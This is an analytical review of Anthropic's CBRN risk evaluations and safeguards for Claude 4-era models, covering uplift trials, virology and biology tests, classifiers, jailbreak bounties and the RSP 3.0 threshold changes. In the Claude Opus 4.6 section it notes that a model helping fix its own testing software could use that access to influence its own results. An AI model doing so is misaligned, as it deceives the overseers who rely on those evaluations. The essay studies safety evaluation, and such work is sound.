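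Anthropic kept its February limits of 2.8 times for acceptable risk and 5 times for significant additional risk. With a control group at 25%, the lower limit corresponds to an average score of 70%. The Claude Opus 4 result was seven percentage points below that limit, but Anthropic judged it "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3", without explaining how close a result had to be to justify that conclusion.

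This caution makes sense because the groups were so small. If the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same score of 63% would have been an uplift of almost 2.9 times. Anthropic doesn't explain what the plus-or-minus figures measure. If they describe how much individual scores varied, and each group had nine people, a rough calculation puts the 95% range at 1.7 to 3.6 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.1 to 2.5 times for Claude Sonnet 4. On those assumptions, Claude Opus 4 may or may not exceed the limit of 2.8 times, but Claude Sonnet 4 probably doesn't. That fits Anthropic's two decisions, although the company didn't publish such a calculation.

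The grading also adds uncertainty. In February, Anthropic had reported an uplift of about 2.1 times for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Deloitte later updated its grading scheme, which lowered the same model's figure to 1.53, but Anthropic did not change the limits of 2.8 and 5. If the update lowered Claude Opus 4's figure in the same proportion, its uplift under the old scheme would have been about 3.5 times, well over the lower limit.

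The upper limit was as puzzling as it had been in February. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an assessment for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) pointed out that 5 times a baseline of 25% is 125%, and that Anthropic had not published the range of possible scores.

Anthropic also gave the upper limit as a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, but didn't define the term. Ho and Berg guessed that it meant the gain divided by the score with the model. For Claude Opus 4, that would be 38 ÷ 63, or about 0.6. But by this definition, 0.8 is equivalent to an uplift of 5 times, so it would be just as impossible to reach. A simpler possibility is that 0.8 means an average score of 80%, which Anthropic had used in February as a sign of ASL-3 capabilities. Claude Opus 4 would then have been 17 percentage points short.

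*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), a paper on comparing companies' thresholds, gives an uplift of 1.82 times for Claude Opus 4. That figure comes from a different trial and can't be compared with 2.53. The paper also objects that Anthropic's trials are not standardized and that nobody outside the company can replicate them.

### The other tests for CBRN-3

Anthropic divides its tests into two types. In a "rule-out" test, a low score is good evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability, but a high score doesn't prove that the model has it. A "rule-in" test sets a higher bar, and passing it suggests that the model has reached the threshold. Most of the tests were rule-out tests. The table leaves out the acquisition trial.

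| Test | Mark | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning by Deloitte's biosecurity experts over three days | No fixed mark; the experts judged whether release without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully raise the risk | Substantially higher risk in some parts of acquiring a weapon, but critical errors | Some improvement, too little to increase harm, and critical errors |
| Two long, multi-step virology tasks | Below 50% rules out CBRN-3; above 80% points to it | 83% and 72% | 55% and 63.5% |
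| Virology questions with images | The experts' average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Questions about biological weapons | At least as good as experts on 27 of 33 | Better on 17 | Better on 17 |
| Laboratory skills | Human level or better on all four parts | Reached on three | Close on three |
| Getting past suppliers' safety screening | Completing the whole task at least once | Not completed | Not completed |

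Claude Opus 4 passed the rule-in mark on one of the two virology tasks. This was the strongest single result in favor of CBRN-3, but the score came from the best of five attempts, and a beginner who got five different answers might not know which one to use. Anthropic wrote only that the results on the two tasks increased its concern. It also found that the finished models did better on one of the tasks than the versions without safety training. Anthropic uses those versions to measure what a model can do when it doesn't refuse, so their scores on other tests may also understate what the models could do.

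The questions with images were of little use for the decision because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already beaten the experts' average. Anthropic called this test "saturated", meaning it could no longer distinguish between models. Ho and Berg thought that was probably a mistake, since the best score by any company's model was then 43.8%. Both can be partly right, because the test can't help show that a model is safe once the model beats the experts, but it could still measure how fast models are improving.

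The most reassuring result came from the weapons questions. Claude Opus 4 did slightly worse on them than earlier models and scored far below the test's threshold. Anthropic gave this result limited weight because people graded the answers by hand and their grades varied a lot.

Several outside testers told Anthropic that Claude Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before. Anthropic mentioned this in both the system card and the safeguards report, so it seems to have influenced the decision. The public can't tell what the testers noticed.

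### How mixed results became a decision

Anthropic had no formula for combining the test results. It had to show that Claude Opus 4 was far enough below CBRN-3, and any serious doubt could prevent it from doing so. The same evidence would not have shown that the model had reached the threshold, because the uplift was under 2.8 times, nobody wrote a workable plan, and the experts found errors that would have stopped many attackers.

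The existing conflict between two versions of the definition made the case harder to judge. Anthropic used the main table's "and" in the system card and Appendix C's "or" in the safeguards report. The experts found substantially higher risk in some parts of acquisition, which comes close to meeting Appendix C's definition but is much further from meeting the main table's. Anthropic didn't have to settle the question because it was applying the safeguards anyway.

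Claude Sonnet 4 deserved more attention than it received. It scored above the 50% rule-out mark on both virology tasks, in a range where Anthropic's scheme called for further evaluation. It also beat the experts on the questions with images. Anthropic ran its uplift trial on an earlier version of the model that was "likely less capable" than the final one, and described the results as initial. It planned more tests but didn't expect them to change the decision.

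The main argument for leaving Claude Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 was that it had improved only a little on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Deloitte's experts found the two models similar, and uplift was 1.70 times with Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.53 times with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This is reasonable evidence if the earlier model was comfortably below the threshold. But Anthropic had predicted in February that its next model might well need ASL-3 safeguards, so there wasn't much room for even a small improvement. Anthropic wrote in the safeguards report that Claude Sonnet 4 "did not approach" the thresholds of concern, which is hard to reconcile with the virology scores. The decision may well have been correct, but it was less cautious than the one about Claude Opus 4.

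### Ruling out CBRN-4

Anthropic was much more confident that Claude Opus 4 had not reached CBRN-4, describing the model as "still far" from that threshold. Anthropic based this judgment on three tests, all in biology.

- **Creative biology:** questions about unusual ways to engineer harmless organisms. Claude Opus 4 averaged 45%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41% and Claude Sonnet 4 37%. There was no pass mark, and Anthropic treated a score similar to the previous model's as weak evidence against CBRN-4.
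- **Computational biology:** six multi-step tasks. On four of them, all the models were clearly below the rule-out mark. On the other two, a substantial share of answers were above it.
- **Questioning by an expert over two days:** again with no fixed mark. The expert found some uplift in at least one place, but no overall advance on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Anthropic's explanation for the two less reassuring computational tasks was that models could sometimes score well by finding or remembering published answers, which doesn't show that they can analyze something new. This is plausible, but it also means the tests needed fixing, and Anthropic planned to improve them.

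Two of the three tests compared Claude Opus 4 with the model before it. Anthropic warned that this method can hide a gradual approach to a threshold, because each step looks small. It therefore didn't treat the creative biology questions as strong evidence. The biologists who wrote those questions expected human experts to score about 10%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already scored well above that.

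Anthropic used the average score for the creative biology questions because an attacker wouldn't know which answers were right. If it had counted the best of 30 attempts at each question, Claude Opus 4 would have scored 81%. An average is a sensible measure for beginners, but CBRN-4 concerns state programs with expert teams, who would be much better at recognizing a good answer. Anthropic had counted the best attempts for the virology tasks, which concerned beginners. It would have been more natural to use the average for those tasks and the best attempts for the creative biology questions.

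The evidence is fairly good that Claude Opus 4 was not a great advance on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in this kind of work, but it is weaker on how far either model was from CBRN-4. Anthropic called its work on the CBRN-4 threats "still preliminary", and it had no ASL-4 safeguards to apply if it had concluded that Claude Opus 4 had reached that threshold.

### Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons

As with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran its own tests only for biological weapons and relied on government bodies for chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. It did not publish their findings.

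The British and American AI safety institutes also tested Claude Opus 4 before its release. Their tests covered CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and the model's ability to act on its own. The system card mentions these tests but does not include the results. The institutes were to receive a copy of Anthropic's full capability report with few redactions.

Concentrating on biology is easy to defend. In its post answering skeptics, Anthropic argued that an attack with a virus could spread far beyond its first target, and that cheaper biological equipment has removed some practical obstacles. But good results in one domain don't show what a model can do in the others. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, by researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, tested whether a model helped nonexperts plan attacks in all four domains and confirmed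 material uplift only for radiological weapons. The result isn't about Claude, but an assessment that concentrated on biology would have missed that uplift.

### The safeguards as Anthropic first deployed them

The ASL-3 safeguards have two parts, one against misuse by users and one against theft. Anthropic built the first part around people who need a model's help again and again over weeks or months, because it believed that most of the danger came from long projects. Its main measures were:

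- Classifiers, which are separate AI models that read what users write and what Claude answers, and block a narrow range of harmful content as it appears.
- Slower and more thorough monitoring after the fact, plus outside firms that watch public forums and black markets for ways around the safeguards.
- A bounty for people who report universal jailbreaks.
- Exemptions from some of the blocking for organizations that do legitimate work in sensitive areas, after Anthropic has checked them.

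Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) puts the rewards at $1,500 to $26,000. According to Perrigo, the program had uncovered one universal jailbreak by the time of the release, and Anthropic had fixed the problem and paid the finder $25,000.

In a separate test of single harmful requests on many subjects, Claude Opus 4 gave harmful answers slightly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, partly because it knew more biology. When Anthropic repeated the biology requests with the new safeguards on, the safeguards blocked all the harmful answers.

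Anthropic added new security controls to protect the model's weights from theft, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. In its standard, Anthropic had expected 5% to 10% of employees to work on security. It reported 5.2%, counting people in related roles.

The security measures protect the whole model, so they reduce the risk from every kind of weapon, but the classifiers were at first "focused exclusively on biological weapons". Anthropic disclosed this in a footnote, where it also said it was considering adding some other CBRN threats. Its announcement described the classifiers more broadly, as blocking harmful CBRN information. Older protections, such as Claude's training to refuse, still applied to requests about chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

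Kaplan told Perrigo that even within biology, Anthropic was aiming to block the worst weapons, such as those that could cause a pandemic, rather than every weapon that could kill people. A broader filter would have interfered with more legitimate research. The focus on biology fits the evidence, since that was the area where Anthropic could not rule out CBRN-3. It fits the policy less well, because the threshold covers all four kinds of weapon and the required standard doesn't distinguish between them.

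Anthropic also had to decide how strong the protections needed to be. The policy required them to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model but gave no numerical standard. Anthropic interpreted this as putting significant obstacles in the way of the most likely routes to harm. It acknowledged that the standard could be read more strictly, and that its protections were weaker against threats that need only a little help from a model or that involve other kinds of weapons. It also measured harm against the tools available in 2023, although the standard's wording sets a baseline that changes over time.

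### What written plans can show

A trial on written plans measures only part of what an attacker would need. Ho and Berg described two objections from people who doubt that language models add much biological risk. The first is that laboratory work depends on physical skills learned through practice, and the second is that an attacker needs a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. They thought the company tests they reviewed addressed neither objection fully, though the acquisition trial might partly address the second. They also thought the importance of hands-on skill might be somewhat overstated, since expert virologists don't seem to rank it far above other obstacles.

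Anthropic largely accepted the limitation. In the system card, it called written trials "substantially weaker proxies" for real attacks, and it relied on an unpublished probabilistic model to estimate what the scores meant in practice. In September 2025 it argued that the trials still mattered because they showed that Claude could give a nonexpert better help than the internet could. People with the Claude 4 models had scored much higher and made far fewer critical mistakes. A 2023 experiment by other researchers had found no significant difference between plans written with and without AI, but Anthropic thought the models had improved since. It described such attacks as unlikely but potentially very harmful, and said its staff disagreed about the size of the risk. It was also helping to fund a larger laboratory study.

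Later research by others shows that the benefit of AI depends on the type of task. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners worked on biology problems at a computer, and access to AI models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The researchers reported a 4.16-fold improvement in accuracy, but the percentages give a ratio of about 3.4, so their figure is probably an odds ratio. On one long virology test, people with AI did no better, scoring 53% against 58% for people without it. The researchers suspected this was because they had given everyone the most important scientific paper, which suggests that the measured benefit also depends on what sources the comparison group has.

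Laboratory results have been much less dramatic. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group had the internet, and the other also had the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers. The participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks on five tasks that together modeled a complex biology project.

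Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and usually got further before they failed. The researchers combined the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

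This suggests that the written trial overstated how much the models of mid-2025 could help a beginner in a laboratory. The whole range is below the 2.8 times that Anthropic considered acceptable, though the two trials' multiples aren't directly comparable. The result isn't conclusive, because so few people finished that the laboratory trial could have missed a real effect on completing the whole project. It also lasted eight weeks, much less than the year that CBRN-3 allows, and a determined attacker might persist longer than a volunteer. On the other hand, Hong and colleagues gave their participants a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker would first have to find.

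Smaller laboratory trials can show even less. Anthropic's own pilot had eight participants, and *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) was also too small for statistically significant results. It recommended that researchers focus on how a model helps people instead of only on whether the average difference is significant. That would suit CBRN-3 well, since the important question is often whether a model gets people past the one step where they would otherwise fail.

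### Caution or a vague threshold

Ho and Berg concluded that the existing tests were not strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. They still thought Anthropic was "largely justified" in applying ASL-3 safeguards, because the tests couldn't rule this out. That reasoning is right under a policy that requires Anthropic to show that a model is safe enough. The weaker laboratory results of 2026 don't change that, since nobody had them in May 2025.

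Ho and Berg were more critical of how little Anthropic had disclosed. Secrecy about dangerous details is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why a company would withhold the range of possible scores or say little about how well it had drawn out a model's abilities. They wrote that, as a result, they mostly had to trust the companies' claims, even though a company has an incentive to underreport risk to avoid the cost of safeguards. Anthropic's decision to treat Claude Opus 4 as if it had reached CBRN-3 went against that incentive.

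Other companies disclosed less. Ho and Berg counted ten biological risk evaluations for Claude Opus 4 and four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and found that only Anthropic had published risk limits for particular tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven companies, of which only Anthropic had reported an uplift trial with people.

The Amazon-led study argues that researchers should fix the threshold, the baseline and the decision rule before they run a trial. Anthropic had published its limits three months earlier and had a control group, but it had no rule for a result just under a limit. Another company could have treated an uplift of 2.53 times as a pass because it was below 2.8, and released the same model under ASL-2 safeguards. It would have had to explain away the virology score and the experts' concerns, but the wording of CBRN-3 would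 not clearly have proved it wrong.

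## June 2025 to February 2026: deciding whether later models had reached CBRN-4

After May 2025, Anthropic gave its strongest new models the same ASL-3 safeguards as Claude Opus 4, so another high score on a CBRN-3 test changed little. The open question was whether a new model had reached CBRN-4, the threshold for substantial help to state weapons programs. Under version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic could release a model with ASL-3 safeguards only if it could rule that out.

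Anthropic ruled out CBRN-4 for Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, Claude Opus 4.5 in November and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. But it became less confident. In September it wrote that it could "confidently rule out" the threshold, and in February it wrote that "the margin for future rule-outs is narrowing".

The table shows the main evidence Anthropic published for each decision. All of it concerns biology. For nuclear and radiological weapons, Anthropic still relied on the National Nuclear Security Administration, whose results it does not publish, and it ran no chemical weapons tests of its own.

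| Test | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative biology questions, average score | 48% | 48% | 52% | 60% |
| Computational biology tasks not clearly below the rule-out mark | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| General biological data analysis | Not run | Not run | Above human experts | Above human experts, on a newer test |
| Trial in which experts wrote a virology protocol | Not run | Not run | 5.8 critical failures out of 18 | 6.6 critical failures out of 18 |
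| Trial of creative work by biology PhDs | Not run | Not run | Not run before release | About twice the control group's score |
| Questioning by outside experts | Not run | Not run | One expert over two days | More than a dozen experts |

### Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5: automated tests only

Neither model met the policy's "notably more capable" standard, so Anthropic did not have to assess them fully. It ran automated tests anyway, but did not run trials with people or have experts question the models.

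Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) described Claude Opus 4.1 as "substantially below concerning thresholds". The model scored 48% on the creative biology questions, against 47% for Claude Opus 4, and did slightly better on two of the six computational tasks. These results are good evidence that little had changed since May, but they add no evidence about how far Claude Opus 4 had been from CBRN-4, which was the weaker part of the May decision.

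Anthropic ruled out CBRN-4 most firmly for Claude Sonnet 4.5, although its evidence was no better than for the other models. Anthropic treated the six computational tasks as evidence against CBRN-4 if a model's average score stayed below the lower of two marks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was clearly below that mark on only three tasks. On two others, some of its answers were above the lower mark, and Anthropic noted only that the averages were below the upper one. Anthropic also thought the model was "trending towards the ability to help accelerate" this kind of work.

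As in May, some high scores may have come from published answers, and Anthropic considered the creative biology questions weak evidence. Anthropic could fairly have concluded that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was not a major advance on earlier models in this area, but "confidently" was too strong for a decision that relied on three tasks and a comparison with those models.

### Claude Opus 4.5 and a limit missed by one point

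Claude Opus 4.5 was the first model since Claude Opus 4 to get a full assessment, and Anthropic added tests it had not used for the May decision.

One test measured basic biological data analysis. It had no direct connection to weapons, but Anthropic reasoned that a model that couldn't speed up scientists' ordinary work was unlikely to transform a state weapons program. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 73% on a set of questions where experts with relevant PhDs scored 62%, so the test could not help rule out that the model had reached CBRN-4.

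In the most informative test, Anthropic asked PhD-level experts to write a detailed laboratory protocol for a difficult virology task. The control group had only the internet, and the other group also had Claude. Deloitte designed the trial and the grading scheme, which listed 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would probably make a protocol unworkable.

Anthropic had decided in advance that either an uplift of more than 2 times or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures would be an important signal of increasing capability.

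| Model | Average score with Claude | Uplift over that trial's control group | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | 1.32 times | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 50% | 1.82 times | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67% | 1.97 times | 5.8 |

The scores aren't directly comparable, because participants had four days in the Claude Opus 4.5 trial and two in the Claude Opus 4 trial. Anthropic therefore calculated each trial's uplift from its own control group.

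The published figures imply that the control group for Claude Opus 4.5 averaged about 34%. The group using Claude would have needed about 68% to reach the uplift limit, and it averaged 67%. In a small trial, one participant's grade could easily shift a group's average by that much.

In May, Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.53 times was too close to a limit of 2.8 to rule out CBRN-3. In November it ruled out CBRN-4 with a result much closer to the limit. Some facts support treating the two cases differently. The November limits were meant to give an early signal, and Anthropic called them "highly conservative". The protocols still contained nearly six critical failures on average. But reaching either limit would have counted as a signal, and the policy required Anthropic to show that the model was far enough below the threshold.

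In May, Anthropic had the stronger safeguards ready, but in November it still had no ASL-4 safeguards, so failing to rule out CBRN-4 could have blocked the release. The system card contains no evidence that this affected the decision.

A biosecurity expert questioned Claude Opus 4.5 for two days. Unlike earlier models, it produced some creative ideas that the expert considered credible, and it made fewer critical errors. Anthropic called this a "preliminary early warning sign" and planned more tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested the model, but Anthropic didn't publish the center's findings.

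In the Claude Opus 4.5 system card, Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached CBRN-4, but said the case was "less clear" than it would like. Elsewhere in the card, it wrote that current models were "significantly far away from the CBRN-4 threshold". It had used almost the same words for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the sentence was probably left over from the earlier document. The "less clear" statement fits the evidence better.

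### Claude Opus 4.6: the automated tests stop helping

By February 2026, Anthropic considered its automated CBRN-4 tests "largely saturated". Claude Opus 4.6 was the first model to pass the lower mark on all six computational biology tasks. It also raised the average score on the creative biology questions to 60%, compared with 14% for biology PhDs on a sample of them. The tests were designed to rule out CBRN-4 capability, so the high scores didn't show that the model had reached it.

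Anthropic dropped some older tests that were no longer useful and kept the main CBRN-3 tests mostly for comparison. Its decision now depended on two trials with people and on questioning by experts.

Anthropic added a creative biology trial to find out whether Claude could raise capable researchers to the level of world-class experts. Twenty people with PhDs in molecular biology had up to 20 hours over three days to write a report on a new biological workflow. Some had only the internet and others also had Claude. Several experts, including former government staff, graded the reports. Anthropic had decided in advance that it would be concerned if the group with Claude did significantly better and at least some participants succeeded completely.

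People with Claude scored about twice as high as the control group. But the graders did not broadly judge any single plan to be highly creative or likely to succeed, so the result did not meet Anthropic's criterion. Anthropic also found no statistically significant difference between Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5, though a trial of this size could miss a fairly large one.

The criterion suits the working definition of CBRN-4, under which a model makes new PhDs nearly as capable as a world-class team. The main definition requires only substantial uplift, and doubling experts' scores might qualify even if nobody finished with an excellent plan after 20 hours.

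**The virology protocol trial.** Anthropic repeated this trial, but would now be concerned only if protocols averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures, down from 4.5. It made the change after experts helped it judge which problems people would meet when carrying out a protocol. The new limit is easy to defend, since a protocol with four critical failures is very unlikely to work.

The timing of the change is more questionable, because Claude Opus 4.5 had been 1.3 failures away from the old limit. The new limit put the same model 4 failures away. Anthropic's account of the earlier limits also left out the limit of 2 times uplift, which Claude Opus 4.5 had almost reached.

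The change did not affect the outcome for Claude Opus 4.6, because its users averaged 6.6 critical failures, which was outside both limits. They scored 52%. Anthropic now reported the Claude Opus 4.5 group's score as 61% instead of 67%, with no explanation beside the figures. Claude Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful on either figure, but its users had three days instead of the earlier group's four.

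Anthropic recruited more than a dozen specialists, including virologists, immunologists and biosecurity researchers, to question Claude Opus 4.6. They found it useful for summarizing research and producing many ideas quickly, but it did not consistently produce new insights, invented citations, and was bad at separating good ideas from implausible ones. Anthropic used these findings and a quantitative risk model to estimate that the help Opus 4.6 would give relevant attackers was below the CBRN-4 threshold.

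The evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 was no more dangerous than Claude Opus 4.5 is fairly good, because the two trials and the experts all supported that conclusion. The evidence that either model was below CBRN-4 is weaker. That question depends on how much a model that doubles experts' scores could help a state program.

Two practical problems made the evidence less certain. First, trials with people take a long time, so Anthropic ran them on an earlier version of the model and relied on the automated tests to show that the released version had comparable abilities. Those tests could still detect some differences, but Anthropic had just called them largely saturated. Second, Anthropic had used Claude Opus 4.6 itself to fix problems in the testing software under time pressure. It acknowledged that a model with harmful goals could use such access to influence its own results, though it found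 no sign that Opus 4.6 had such goals.

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the newsletter writer thezvi agreed with releasing the model under ASL-3 safeguards but thought Anthropic's process "is breaking down" and might not reach the right answer for a future Claude Opus 5.

### Why CBRN-4 is harder to rule out than CBRN-3

To test for CBRN-3, Anthropic can recruit people with basic technical backgrounds, roughly the group the threshold describes, give half of them Claude and compare the results. It can't run the same kind of trial for CBRN-4, because it can't recruit a state weapons program. The nearest substitute is PhDs working alone for a few days, but a real program has specialists who work together for years, with laboratories and perhaps classified information.

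This affects how to interpret an uplift figure. If a state's team would score 60% on the virology task without Claude, even a perfect score with Claude would be an uplift of less than 1.7 times. The uplift could never reach a limit of 2 times, however much the remaining 40% mattered in practice. But a team that good may need so little help that a model useful to lone PhDs adds almost nothing.

Critical errors are also less reassuring for CBRN-4 than for CBRN-3, because an expert team can test each step and correct it, while a beginner may follow bad advice without noticing. Suppose a plan contains five critical errors. A beginner with a 10% chance of catching each one has a 1 in 100,000 chance of catching all five, while a state team with a 90% chance of catching each one has about a 59% chance. The experts in Anthropic's trial still left errors in their protocols, but they worked on paper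 and could not find mistakes by trying the steps.

Many biologists can spot the mistakes in a beginner's plan, but few people know enough to judge whether a new idea would help a leading weapons program, and much of the knowledge required is secret. If the idea is new, experts may disagree about whether it would work, and nobody can responsibly test it. Anthropic's experts noticed that Claude Opus 4.6 presented good and bad ideas with similar confidence, so a grader can't rely on the model's own assessment either.

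Anthropic described much of this problem when it released Claude Opus 4.5, saying it had a limited understanding of the state programs, the abilities that mattered to them and how those abilities translated into real danger, partly because it lacked access to the information. It also explained CBRN-4 as raising a "second-tier" state bioweapons program to the level of a "first-tier" one. This differs from both definitions in the policy because it combines the main definition's starting point, a state program, with the working definition's end point. A model that greatly improved a program without raising it to the first tier would meet the main definition but not this one.

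### What the laboratory evidence adds

Anthropic cited no laboratory results for its decisions on Claude Opus 4.5 or Claude Opus 4.6. It wrote in both system cards that it was still unsure how much hands-on skill mattered.

In the largest relevant study, by Hong and colleagues, 153 beginners worked in a laboratory for eight weeks, and those with AI were no more likely to complete the core tasks than those without it. The trial ended in August 2025, before Anthropic released either model. One of its researchers, writing for METR (2026), said the team ran it because OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but nobody knew whether a beginner could use such answers to do laboratory work successfully.

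Active Site, which ran the trial, reported in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the AI group had a higher success rate on 16 of 17 smaller measures, though the overall trend was not statistically significant.

Even a clear result would have been weak evidence about CBRN-4, because the participants had minimal laboratory experience and a lack of practical skill may have held them back. A state's scientists already have that skill, so a model that gives them a better idea or a faster analysis may help them much more than it helps a beginner. A laboratory trial with experienced scientists on a difficult but harmless project would be better evidence, but neither system card describes one.

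Laboratory uplift is also hard to convert into risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be only twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found that AI made beginners five times as successful. These estimates concern beginners, so Anthropic would need a different estimate for states.

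### Two thresholds that were becoming hard to rule out

In this period, Anthropic warned about two thresholds, CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4, the latter of which concerns automating a junior researcher's work. The two thresholds are easy to confuse because Anthropic often used "ASL-4" for both in its system cards.

Anthropic wrote of Claude Opus 4.5 that "confidently ruling out these thresholds is becoming increasingly difficult", because the model was doing very well on the tests meant to rule them out and because parts of both thresholds were inherently hard to measure. It also warned that a clear case for ruling out either threshold might soon be "difficult or impossible under the current regime". It repeated both warnings for Claude Opus 4.6.

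Other statements applied only to one threshold.

| CBRN-4 | AI R&D-4 |
|---|---|
| The case for ruling it out was less clear than Anthropic would like, for both Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 | The case for Claude Opus 4.6 was "more tenuous than for any previous model" |
| The margin for ruling out future models was narrowing | Models in the near future would very probably be able to cross the threshold |
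| Anthropic did not understand state programs well enough | Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees |

For AI R&D-4, Anthropic found a way to follow its policy without deciding exactly when a model reached the threshold. If a model did reach it, the policy would require ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case that Anthropic had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals. Anthropic promised to write a report meeting that standard for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

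Anthropic had no similar solution for CBRN-4, because it could not apply ASL-4 safeguards that did not yet exist. It promised only to work more on understanding the threats and improving its tests and safeguards. It released another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on February 17, 2026. A week later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced CBRN-4, before Anthropic had published a description of the safeguards the threshold was supposed to require.

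## February 2026: version 3.0 replaces both thresholds

Version 3.0 of the RSP, which took effect on February 24, 2026, replaced CBRN-3 with a threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, and CBRN-4 with a threshold for novel ones. Anthropic later shortened their names to CB-1 and CB-2. It also changed what happens when a model reaches the higher threshold, which matters more than the new wording.

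### Known weapons: CBRN-3 becomes CB-1

The table compares Anthropic's wording in version 2.2 with Anthropic's wording in version 3.0.

| Element | CBRN-3 | CB-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Person | "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" | The same |
| Help | "significantly help" | The same |
| Outcome | "create/obtain and deploy" | The same |
| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Chemical and biological |
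| Scale of harm | None given | "serious potential for catastrophic damages" |

The scale of harm excludes crude weapons that could injure only a few people, which CBRN-3 covered if read literally. Anthropic had always concentrated on far worse weapons, so this brings the text closer to its practice. But version 3.0 no longer defines a catastrophe with a number. In 2023, the word meant thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It now refers generally to the most severe harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". An attack that killed 5,000 people would have met the 2023 definition but might not meet the new one.

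Anthropic also dropped Appendix C, which contained more detailed definitions. This settled the earlier conflict between "and" and "or" in favor of "and", the harder version to meet.

Version 3.0 dropped the appendix, and with it the one-year time limit and the 2023 baseline. It requires regular Risk Reports, and the first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), compares a model's help with "what's currently available on the public internet". If that is now the baseline, it will rise again as free AI tools improve.

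### Novel weapons: CBRN-4 becomes CB-2

Anthropic changed much more of the second definition.

| Element | CBRN-4 | CB-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | "moderately resourced state programs" with expert teams | "threat actors (for example, moderately resourced expert-backed teams)" |
| Help | "substantially uplift" | "significantly help" |
| Outcome | Better "development capabilities" | "create/obtain and deploy" |
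| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Chemical and biological |
| Novelty | One of three examples of uplift | Part of the threshold's title |
| Scale of harm | None given | "catastrophic damages far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19" |

Threat actors now include terrorist groups and lone scientists as well as state programs. In practice, Anthropic still started with fairly well-resourced weapons programs. It planned to consider small groups and individuals once models became capable enough to make the threat from programs plausible.

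The new scale of harm is extreme. Anthropic cites estimates that COVID-19 caused 7 to 13 million excess deaths and reduced economic output by $13.8 trillion. A weapon that could kill a million people would therefore not meet the threshold. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, calls this a "super high threshold" and says the word "chemical" could presumably be removed. Anthropic's own analysis supports this, because it expects that chemical attackers would need many smaller attacks to cause a catastrophe, which would give the authorities chances to stop them.

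Anthropic did not define "novel", which appears in the threshold's title but not in the sentence that follows. The Risk Report clarifies the term slightly by including known weapons that someone has deliberately made more damaging. Anthropic kept the CB-2 wording in version 3.1 and revised it in version 3.3, in May 2026.

### Why radiological and nuclear weapons dropped out

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing for GovAI, pointed out that version 3.0 does not explain why it leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic did explain in a footnote to the Risk Report, though, that knowledge can greatly speed up work on chemical and biological weapons, whereas the main obstacle to radiological and nuclear weapons is getting the materials. It described chemical and biological weapons as its focus "for the time being" and said it was still working with the US Department of Energy on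 nuclear risks.

This is a good argument about beginners, who are very unlikely to obtain nuclear material however much they learn from a model. It is weaker for governments, which were the concern of CBRN-4, because one that already has the material may lack expertise. The Amazon-led study of nonexperts found that a model improved their plans for radiological attacks, but they would still need the material, and the damage would probably not be catastrophic by Anthropic's definition.

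The change had little effect on what Anthropic did. It had never run its own nuclear or radiological tests, and its classifiers at first covered only biology. Its usage policy still prohibits help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so thezvi's summary, "we don't care anymore", overstates the change.

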